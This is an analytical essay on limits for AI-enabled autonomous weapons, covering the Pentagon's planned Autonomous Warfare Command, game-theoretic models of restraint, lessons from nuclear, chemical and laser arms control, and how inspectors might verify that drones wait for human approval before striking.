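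Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It doesn't exist yet, although some reports have the Pentagon setting it up in October. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the target date is 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon wants Congress to pass the necessary legislation first. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth said on 14 October that each military service would set up its own component of the command.

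Preparations for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command are moving quickly. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for nominating its commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It describes the mission as building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them.

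"Autonomous" in the command's name seems to mean mostly "unmanned". A remotely piloted drone with a fibre-optic cable would fit the mission. The published description neither requires human approval of strikes nor rules it out, but the command will create pressure to do without it. An army that buys hundreds of thousands of drones also has to find operators for them, and each operator it can do without makes the cost exchange look better. The advice the command gets will probably also favour less human control. Luckey, Elon Musk and the former politician Newt Gingrich are the three directors of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech.

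NATO allies disagree about binding rules. At the Geneva talks in November 2026, the United Kingdom and Turkey were among the countries that resisted them, and two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States did too. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Belgium was among the countries that wanted rules.

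The resistance to a treaty suggests that several allies want to keep the option of using weapons that let machines decide, because a government certain it would never use them would give up little by promising not to. A government that doesn't want machines to decide could still oppose a treaty, for fear that a careless definition would cover its missile defences or that Russia would sign and cheat. Zeniewski reports in *Germany makes strategic push towards autonomous defence systems* that Germany, long known for caution, is now moving towards automation and AI. The restraint Papperger described is therefore a current preference of some NATO members, and no enemy has yet severely tested it.

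### How much an enemy would gain

An enemy whose weapons attack without human approval would be only slightly faster in most attacks, although people usually assume that speed would be its advantage. A drone that flies 20 km at 100 km/h is in the air for 12 minutes, so if an operator takes 30 seconds to approve the strike, the attack takes about 4% longer. Often the operator can do the checking while the drone is on its way, which adds no time. Human approval would take too long when an incoming rocket is only a few metres away, but even Rheinmetall lets the machine act in that case.

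Saving manpower is a bigger advantage. Suppose 1,000 drones reach their targets within ten minutes and an operator needs one minute to approve each strike. An army that requires approval needs 100 trained operators, while one that doesn't needs hardly any. Jamming adds to this advantage, because a drone that needs approval is useless when its link fails, unless it is controlled by cable or its operator chose the target earlier.

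An army with a human in the loop could therefore still fight, but it would need more people and better radio links, and it would have to forgo some attacks that an unrestrained enemy could carry out. Over a long war that could matter a great deal, particularly for a country with few soldiers. Papperger called the situation difficult, according to dpa's paraphrase, and that seems about right.

### Two games with different rules

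Whether a common rule could hold depends on what each side would prefer if it could choose for both. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, shows the difference these preferences make. Suppose NATO and an enemy each choose either to automate or to hold back, meaning that a person approves every strike on people or crewed vehicles. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell gives NATO's result first and the enemy's second.

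In the first game, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. They might dislike automation because their machines would sometimes hit their own troops, or because they fear the machines could start a war that nobody ordered.

| Assurance game | Enemy holds back | Enemy automates |
|---|---|---|
| **NATO holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **NATO automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If NATO knows that the enemy is holding back, it does best to hold back too, because its payoff is then 4 instead of 3. But if NATO expects the enemy to automate, it does better to automate as well, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Two armies that both want restraint can therefore end up automating purely because each suspects the other will.

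How much trust each side needs depends on how bad the result would be if its trust were misplaced. Let p be the probability that the enemy holds back. NATO's expected result is 4p + 1(1 − p) if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) if it automates, so holding back is better when p is above 50%. If being the only one to hold back meant losing a war, NATO's result in that case might fall from 1 to −7, and it would then need to be more than 90% sure that the enemy would hold back. An agreement can work in this game without punishment if it gives each side enough reason to believe the other, and visits, joint tests and published orders would all help with that.

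In the second game, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by automating while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Enemy holds back | Enemy automates |
|---|---|---|
| **NATO holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **NATO automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now automating gains one point whatever the other side does. Both therefore automate and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust makes matters worse here, since an army that is sure of its enemy's restraint can exploit it. A rule holds only if cheating is likely enough to be costly. If q is the chance of detection, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating, the condition is

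q · F > g

With a gain of 1 and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 5 to deter cheating. With a 50% chance, it only has to exceed 2, so better detection can replace harsher punishment. The penalty can be retaliation. If the other side starts automating too, the cheater falls from 3 points to 2 for as long as that lasts. At a 20% chance of detection, the retaliation would have to last more than five years to deter an army from cheating for one year.

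In war, the threat of sanctions will do little to deter a government that expects cheating to save it from defeat. Russia has been under heavy sanctions since 2022, so the threat of a few more is unlikely to change its behaviour.

The two sides may also have different preferences. If NATO has those in the first table and the enemy has those in the second, the enemy will automate whatever NATO does, and NATO's best reply is to automate too. Restraint based on trust alone therefore works only if both sides want it.

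### Telling the games apart

Governments won't publish their payoffs, but some of their actions reveal them. An army playing the first game would slow its own automation if it had good evidence that the enemy was holding back, while one playing the second would continue. If units in the field are allowed to switch off human approval but keep choosing not to, their commanders evidently think automation does more harm than good. If the units switch it off whenever the rules allow, their commanders evidently disagree. Willingness to show inspectors how a weapon works would suggest that an army is playing the first game, but a refusal would be weaker evidence, because armies keep secrets for many reasons.

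The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Both armies still mostly let an operator choose the target before software takes over, but this could equally reflect restraint or software that isn't good enough. If Ukrainian experts have correctly read the code of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, the attack suggests that Russia doesn't hold back when it has something that works. Russia also blocked formal treaty negotiations in Geneva. The second table probably describes attack drones in this war better, so Papperger's rule would need detection and penalties as well as a declaration.

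That need not be true everywhere. Two states at peace could well be playing the first game if each has more to lose from an accidental clash than to gain from a slightly cheaper drone fleet. Neither table really fits defences like StrikeShield, because a state loses little when the other side can stop a rocket.

### The landmine treaty on Russia's border

Recent withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines are the strongest reason to doubt common rules. The treaty had more than 160 member states before Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia and said that its war against Ukraine had made them less safe. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not allow a country to leave in the middle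 of a war.

Russia never joined the treaty, so these countries had always accepted a limit that their most dangerous neighbour did not. Finland even destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. After 2022, however, they thought a Russian invasion was more likely. Restraint that does a country no harm in peacetime can become very dangerous when war seems likely, and governments that sincerely supported a rule may then abandon it.

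Finland wants mines mainly because it has a border of more than 1,300 km to defend and far fewer soldiers than Russia. It would still have had that reason if Russia had joined the mine ban in 1997 and kept every promise, so including the enemy in a rule, as Papperger thinks is necessary, may not be enough. A small country would want autonomous weapons for a similar reason, since they let it fight with fewer operators, and a worldwide rule would leave it just as short of people. To keep such a country in, the rule would have to allow it some other way of defending itself, such as piloted drones or automatic defences against missiles.

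Still, the great majority of members remain in the treaty. They include Norway, which also borders Russia, although its border is only about 198 km long. The members that left had to do so openly, with votes in parliament and six months' notice, whereas a company or an army can drop its own policy without telling anyone.

### When speed hurts the side that has it

A landmine is fairly predictable for the army that laid it and kept a map, but an army that lets machines choose their targets takes on risks to itself. Those risks weaken the argument that it has to use such machines if its enemy does.

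An army that uses AI to pick targets puts its own troops at risk first. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, so recognising a T-72 does not establish whose it is. If 40 of an army's own tanks and 10 enemy tanks are in the same area, and the program is equally likely to pick any of them, the army should expect four out of five hits to be on its own side. Commanders can avoid this by allowing attacks only beyond a certain line. That works while the front stands still, but nobody knows where the line is during a breakthrough or a retreat, when speed would be most useful.

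People make such mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his service in an American Ranger platoon to argue for human judgment, beginning with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. But a tired platoon makes its mistake in one place, and somebody may shout in time to stop the next shot. If 500 drones run the same faulty program, they can all make the same mistake before anyone notices the first. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

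Automated weapons can also start a fight that neither government wants. Suppose a reconnaissance drone strays over a border, an automatic battery misidentifies it as an attack and fires at its launch site, and the neighbour's battery fires back. Within a minute, the two states are exchanging fire without anyone in either capital having decided to. Having an officer take 30 seconds to check by telephone before the first battery fired would have been more valuable than the time saved.

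These risks change the second table. If automating lowers an army's score by two points, through losses of its own troops and accidental clashes, it brings 2 instead of 4 when the enemy holds back, and 0 instead of 2 when the enemy automates. Holding back brings 3 and 1, which is better in both cases, so the army has reason to hold back even without a treaty. If the reduction is only half a point, the dilemma remains.

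No one knows which figure is closer to the truth, and armies may find out only by using the weapons. As recognition software improves, the weapons will hit fewer of their owners' tanks, which will weaken one of the selfish reasons for restraint. Governments that want a rule would therefore probably find it easier to agree on one while their generals still distrust the weapons.

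## What rules like those for nuclear weapons could be

Papperger told dpa that AI in weapons needs limits like those for nuclear weapons, but he didn't specify which ones. Governments have made rules about who may own nuclear weapons, how many they may keep and whether they may test them. They have done much less to regulate who or what decides to fire, which is Papperger's concern.

History gives his comparison some support. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Nine countries have them, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might in the 1970s. Treaties contributed to these outcomes, but so did the end of the Cold War and the cost of building a bomb. Several of those treaties were in poor shape by the end of 2026.

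### The bargain and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons but agreed to pursue disarmament. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

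Members review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused to accept it. The treaty remains in force.

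An AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let a few countries keep autonomous weapons while the rest gave them up in exchange for civilian AI. It would come too late, because Russia and Ukraine reportedly already have such weapons, built from cheap parts. Almost anyone can already buy civilian AI, so the countries keeping the weapons would have little to offer the others. Even if every country kept to the agreement, those allowed the weapons could still let machines make every decision.

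The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without the bomb keep their promise. Its inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping with uranium and plutonium. For each plant they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + received − shipped) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 520 kg left when the inspectors measure it. There should be 550 kg, so 30 kg is missing. The agency treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plant's managers have to explain the shortfall. Between visits, cameras and seals that show tampering let the agency keep track of material it has already measured.

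That tracking has broken down in Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and again in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's enriched uranium, and Tehran says the war made inspections impossible, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Inspectors can count the uranium again if Iran lets them back in, but they will have trouble establishing what happened to it while they were away.

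An AI agency would have no material like uranium to weigh. If an engineer copies a targeting program onto a thousand drones, the original stays on the engineer's computer, so inspectors couldn't detect the copying by looking for a missing stock. The agency could count drones or chips instead, but it couldn't tell from those counts whether a person approves the strikes.

### Limits on tests and numbers

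The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. A worldwide network of stations already monitors for tests, using seismometers, underwater microphones and filters that catch radioactive particles. If the treaty enters into force, inspectors will be able to search an area of up to 1,000 km², according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

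Very small nuclear tests are hard to detect. At the NPT conference, the United States accused China of carrying out a prohibited test in 2020, and joined Britain and France in calling for better detection of tests "of any yield". According to Flatoff and Kimball, American diplomats also tried to remove support for the test ban from the final draft, but it stayed in because most other countries wanted it.

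A test ban for autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to enforce. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other continents, but a drone choosing its own target looks like any other drone flight, and engineers can do much of the testing in a simulator. A ban would also be a bad idea, because armies need to test recognition software more, particularly on civilian vehicles, and a test ban makes sense only for weapons whose owners already know they work.

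Numerical limits worked better for nuclear weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors visited bases to confirm the number of warheads on a missile, and could watch weapons being converted or eliminated. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

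*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to New START's main limits, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. The three countries' presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". By December there were no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). A conference paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) notes that the nuclear-weapon states now have no legally binding, verifiable agreement on the size of their arsenals.

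A similar ceiling could work for large autonomous weapons, such as unmanned warships or combat aircraft, which countries own in small numbers and satellites can see. It wouldn't work for small drones, because armies use up thousands each week and a drone that needs human approval to attack looks the same as one that doesn't. Even for large weapons, a ceiling of 500 autonomous warships would still allow up to 500 ships to attack without human approval.

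### The ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans using, threatening to use and owning nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to an Associated Press report in WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports, and agreed on a programme to help victims of nuclear tests.

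The treaty hasn't removed any warheads, but its supporters think it has some effect on countries that haven't joined. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and that France had expanded compensation for victims during it. These steps benefit the people concerned, but their timing is weak evidence that the conference caused them.

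A ban on autonomous weapons could easily have the same result, with countries that don't build them joining and the main producers staying out. It would bind its members and might make investors and engineers elsewhere more reluctant to fund or build these weapons, but the enemy whose army worries Papperger is the least likely to join.

### Locks on warheads

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks called permissive action links. A crew can't arm the warhead without a code, which it receives only with an authorised order. On later models, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon. No treaty requires these locks, so the diplomatic failures of 2026 didn't affect them.

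An attack drone could have a similar lock. The circuit that sets off its warhead would not work until it received a one-time code from the operator's control station, and the recognition program would have no way to produce the code. Somebody who changed the drone's software could then make it find a lorry and fly into it, but not set off the warhead. The drone would need its radio link, a cable or a code sent in advance to arm the warhead, so jamming would remain a problem.

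Such a lock would prevent accidental firing and stop thieves or a soldier acting without authorization. It would do much less to stop an army that wanted to leave people out of the decision, because the army issues the codes and its programmers could write a script that sends one whenever a drone requests it. Nuclear locks work because the government that owns the weapon is afraid of losing control of it. The lock would work very well for an army with the same fear about its drones, and Rheinmetall could offer one now without waiting for the United Nations to act.

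### One sentence from Lima

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Reuters reported in Dawn that China's official summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

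The requirement that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons is the only one of these rules that matches what Papperger asked for. It lets the United States and China keep every warhead they own, build more and put AI in the missiles. Papperger likewise wants to keep selling weapons with AI in them, provided a human decides when to fire. A nuclear lock serves a similar purpose, but a government installs it for its own reasons and has no obligation to anyone else to do so.

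The Lima commitment is also the weakest of the rules. It is a sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and the countries haven't made it a treaty. It doesn't define "human control" and has no inspectors.

Attempts to extend the commitment to other countries have gone badly. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" of those systems until all nuclear weapons are gone (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). No nuclear-armed country voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*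 reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The Lima sentence is about the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution covers the whole apparatus of command, control and communications, so this is not necessarily the retreat from Lima that it looks like. A government might want software in that apparatus to sort radar signals while a president still makes the decision. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to that decision, and they could vote against the resolution without breaking their promise.

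A draft at the NPT conference then included the principle, calling for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the next version, which the conference's president circulated on 21 May 2026, dropped the phrase and mentioned only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of new technologies. The conference failed, so the weaker wording was not adopted either.

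In November 2026, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends the principle in the Lima sentence to conventional weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording permits most of what worries Papperger. A general could order an attack by a thousand drones and let each drone choose its own victim, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation.

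It is also unusually easy for governments to promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons. A government might have to decide whether to use them once in its history, and it gains little by leaving that decision to a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. A brigade with attack drones may have to decide whether to fire several hundred times a day, and it needs fewer operators if machines make those decisions. Two governments that sincerely make the promise about nuclear weapons might therefore refuse to make it about drones.

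Even the nuclear promise leaves open how much the human controls. In March 2026 the head of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to their mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, warned in July that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026)). A president with ten minutes to respond to a software-filtered warning is in much the same position as the soldier at the bridge looking at a lorry with a frame around it.

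### Where the comparison breaks down

Scholars have compared nuclear and AI arms control for years, and few think the nuclear rules can simply be copied. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas draws partly encouraging lessons from the nuclear case. International norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised groups of experts can get governments to negotiate. But complicated military systems have unforeseen accidents, so he considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

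*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also takes nuclear arms control as its main model, though it concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. One reason it gives is that advanced military AI poses dangers on a comparable scale. That may be true of an AI system that helps run a nuclear arsenal, but it isn't true of an armed vehicle at a bridge or anything else Rheinmetall showed at Eurosatory. This difference matters because fear of annihilation did much to persuade the superpowers to negotiate.

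Civilian and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235 and bomb material around 90%, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell them apart. But a program that keeps a camera on a footballer and one that keeps a drone on a tank may share most of their code and differ mainly in the pictures engineers used to train them.

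Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a country needs to get a forbidden weapon once it decides to break the rules. For a country with civilian nuclear plants, it may be weeks or months, which gives others time to notice and respond. If a drone's approval step is a software setting, the breakout time is the time it takes to update the software, so passing an inspection one day doesn't assure compliance the next.

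Finally, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas armies use attack drones every day. They would be constantly tempted to break a rule about drones, and a single violation would shock people less than a nuclear explosion would. But frequent use helps enforcement in one way, because every strike leaves wreckage and often a video. The other side is bound to recover some of the drones when a country uses thousands of them, whereas a warhead can stay hidden in a bunker for decades.

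Much of the recent work on checking AI agreements avoids these difficulties by focusing on large-scale computing hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on AI that takes very large numbers of specialised chips to develop, because checks seem more feasible there. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes chips that keep logs for inspectors to read. These ideas are sensible for data centres full of expensive chips, but they don't help much with a drone that runs on a hobbyist's $100 computer.

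### Gas and blinding lasers

Rules on how armies use weapons can be useful even without limits on the weapons themselves. The laws of war forbid soldiers to shoot prisoners, and enforcing that doesn't require inspectors to count rifles. Armies teach their soldiers the rule, courts punish some of those who break it, and each side worries about its own soldiers held by the enemy. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve each strike would let an army own drones but restrict how it uses them.

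Two very different agreements have restricted chemical weapons, so supporters of such a rule are only half right when they cite them, as they often do, as a case where restrictions worked without nuclear-style inspection. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war and had no inspectors. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of gas, but none of them used it on the battlefields of Europe. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, however, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who couldn't retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation evidently explains much of the restraint in Europe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) similarly says that states enforce arms control in general mostly through reciprocity.

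The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned owning the weapons, and it does have inspectors. They visit declared sites, take samples and compare a country's trade figures with its records, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A member can demand a surprise inspection of another, although none did in the convention's first 25 years. By 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

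The 1925 agreement is closer to what Papperger wants. Its record suggests that a rule on conduct can hold between armies of similar strength, but is less likely to protect a weak army facing a strong one.

The ban on blinding lasers is the clearer precedent. In 1995, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The agreement has no inspectors. It also works quite well for a technology with many legitimate uses, because it bans only weapons specifically designed to blind. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though some of these can damage an eye.

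The ban has held, and no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon of war. But armies gave up little by accepting it, since they have plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Requiring human approval is a much bigger sacrifice, so the temptation to cheat is greater. The line is also harder to draw. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed. The rule against blinding people is clear, but "a human takes the final decision" has at least two meanings, as Papperger's own product range shows.

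Few arms control agreements outside the nuclear field have proper inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since 1945. These are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. A rule on AI in weapons that didn't provide for inspectors would therefore be fairly normal, but it would be weak against an army that expects to win by cheating and is unlikely to be caught.

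### What an inspector could learn from a drone

Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every strike on people or crewed vehicles, and that each may inspect the other's depots. An inspector visits a depot holding 400 attack drones of the same model. Their software can recognise lorries and steer the drones into them. One line in a settings file determines whether each drone waits for an operator's approval before it attacks.

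She starts with the outside, which reveals very little. There is a camera, a computer, a warhead and an antenna. The antenna shows that an operator could send an approval, but not that the program waits for one.

She then connects her laptop to 20 randomly chosen drones and reads the setting. All 20 require approval. If the army had switched approval off on 40 of the 400, she would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one, so the result is some evidence that it had not. But the result only covers the day of her visit. If changing the setting by cable takes two minutes, five technicians could change all 400 in under three hours after she leaves. Adding a warhead to a missile takes a crew, a crane and much longer, which is partly why New START's inspectors could learn more from a day's visit.

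The setting might also be a decoy that does nothing, so she needs to see the program's source code, the text that programmers write. It is hard to read how a neural network recognises a lorry, but the approval step is probably ordinary code, a few lines that make the program wait for the signal. A competent engineer can find those lines and check that no other path through the code triggers the warhead. This would be much harder if a single network turned camera pictures directly into steering commands.

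She must also make sure that the drones run the code she has read. She can compile the code herself and calculate the program's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. If a drone's program has the same hash, it is the same program. She should read the drone's memory chip with her own equipment, because someone could have programmed the drone to report the right hash while running different code.

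The army will object, with some reason, that an enemy who has seen the recognition software can work out how to fool it. New START dealt with a similar problem by having inspectors count warheads under covers that hid their design. An army could likewise separate the approval code from the recognition software and show inspectors only the approval code, provided they could confirm that the hidden software had no connection of its own to the warhead.

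A flight test is more convincing to watch, but it cannot prove that a drone will always wait for approval. The inspector asks the army to remove the explosive, launch the drone at an empty lorry and withhold approval. Then she has someone jam the link. If the drone dives into the lorry, the army has broken the rule. If it circles and returns, she knows only that it complied in that test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced the pollution in the exhaust while the test lasted. A drone's software could likewise use the date or location to detect a test, and wait for approval only then.

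So the inspector can establish that this model is able to wait for a human and that the drones she examined were set to do so, but not that they will be set that way when the army uses them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes human control built into a weapon's design from control as a "finger on the button". She can examine the design at the depot, but she needs evidence from actual strikes to check the second kind of control.

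The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify human control of weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered. They would keep the records secret but give an international body a cryptographic hash of each one. If an inspector later asked about a strike, the army would hand over the record, and the inspector could check it against the hash deposited at the time. The army couldn't change the record afterwards without being detected, and it wouldn't have to reveal its operations while they were still going on.

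For a drone that destroys itself on impact, the control station would have to keep the record. The system would then reveal whether an army had tampered with its records, but it could miss a strike that nobody recorded. Suppose the army launches 1,000 drones in a month and deposits 250 records of approved strikes. The other 750 might have attacked without approval, or the enemy might have jammed them or shot them down. Since the Bundeswehr reportedly expects a hit rate of about 25% in combat, a gap of that size wouldn't be suspicious. The inspector would need to compare the records with wreckage, videos and satellite pictures of places that drones hit.

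A record also wouldn't prove that the operator paid attention. It could show that someone used the operator's key to approve a strike, and which picture was on the screen. The timing of approvals would help reveal cheating or carelessness. An operator who approved eighteen strikes in one minute can't have examined them properly, and approvals that always arrive within a hundredth of a second of the request probably come from a script. But someone could disguise the script by adding a random delay.

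Together, these methods would make cheating harder and riskier, because the army would have to falsify code, records and timings consistently, and many soldiers and programmers would know about it. That might be enough between countries at peace. During a war, the inspector would probably never reach the depot, just as the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium. Only the enemy's engineers would then examine the drones, working from wreckage. Engineers found readable files in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted them, and the next manufacturer will probably encrypt its files.

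## Ethics council, UN resolution or treaty

Papperger told dpa that the limits have to come from "an ethics council or a UN resolution". An ethics council can only advise. A UN resolution is either a recommendation or a binding order, depending on which UN body adopts it. A treaty, which he didn't mention, binds the states that join it.

### Ethics councils that deal with weapons

Germany's national Ethics Council advises the government and parliament. Its 2023 opinion on AI covered medicine, schools, public debate and public administration, but not weapons. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and limited it to non-military uses. Papperger would therefore need a new council, or one of the few that already work on weapons.

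The ethics body closest to his industry is the expert forum for FCAS, the project for a fighter aircraft and accompanying drones that France and Germany launched in 2017. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up the forum in 2019 to discuss the responsible use of new technology in the project. It considers how engineers can design such a system so that a person stays responsible for what it does. The forum began before any aircraft had been built, when design changes are cheapest, but it has no power to stop Airbus from building anything.

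In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but to allow, under conditions, weapons with some autonomous functions. The defence minister had already ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2019, so the advice mostly refined an existing policy. In the United States, an advisory board proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. A later minister can easily drop such principles.

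Norway's Council on Ethics has more influence because it advises an investor. It recommends which companies the country's oil fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, should not own. On its advice, the finance ministry excluded several makers of cluster munitions in 2005, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, three years before governments agreed on a treaty against those weapons. A similar recommendation about autonomous weapons would worry a listed company like Rheinmetall, but not a Russian state arms factory, which has no Norwegian shareholders.

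### Two kinds of UN resolution

In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions on weapons are recommendations. If Papperger wanted one of these, he already had three. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has returned to the subject every year since. These are the votes in its disarmament committee, in which all members sit:

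| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finishing a draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on "an instrument" |

The wording of the 2025 request comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025), the campaign for a treaty. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. In the vote of 29 October 2026, the other opponents were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his accounts are detailed but not neutral.

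The large majority is a little misleading. The 2026 resolution calls for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, so a government could vote in favour and still oppose a treaty.

The Security Council is much more powerful, because the UN Charter requires all member states to carry out its decisions. But a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

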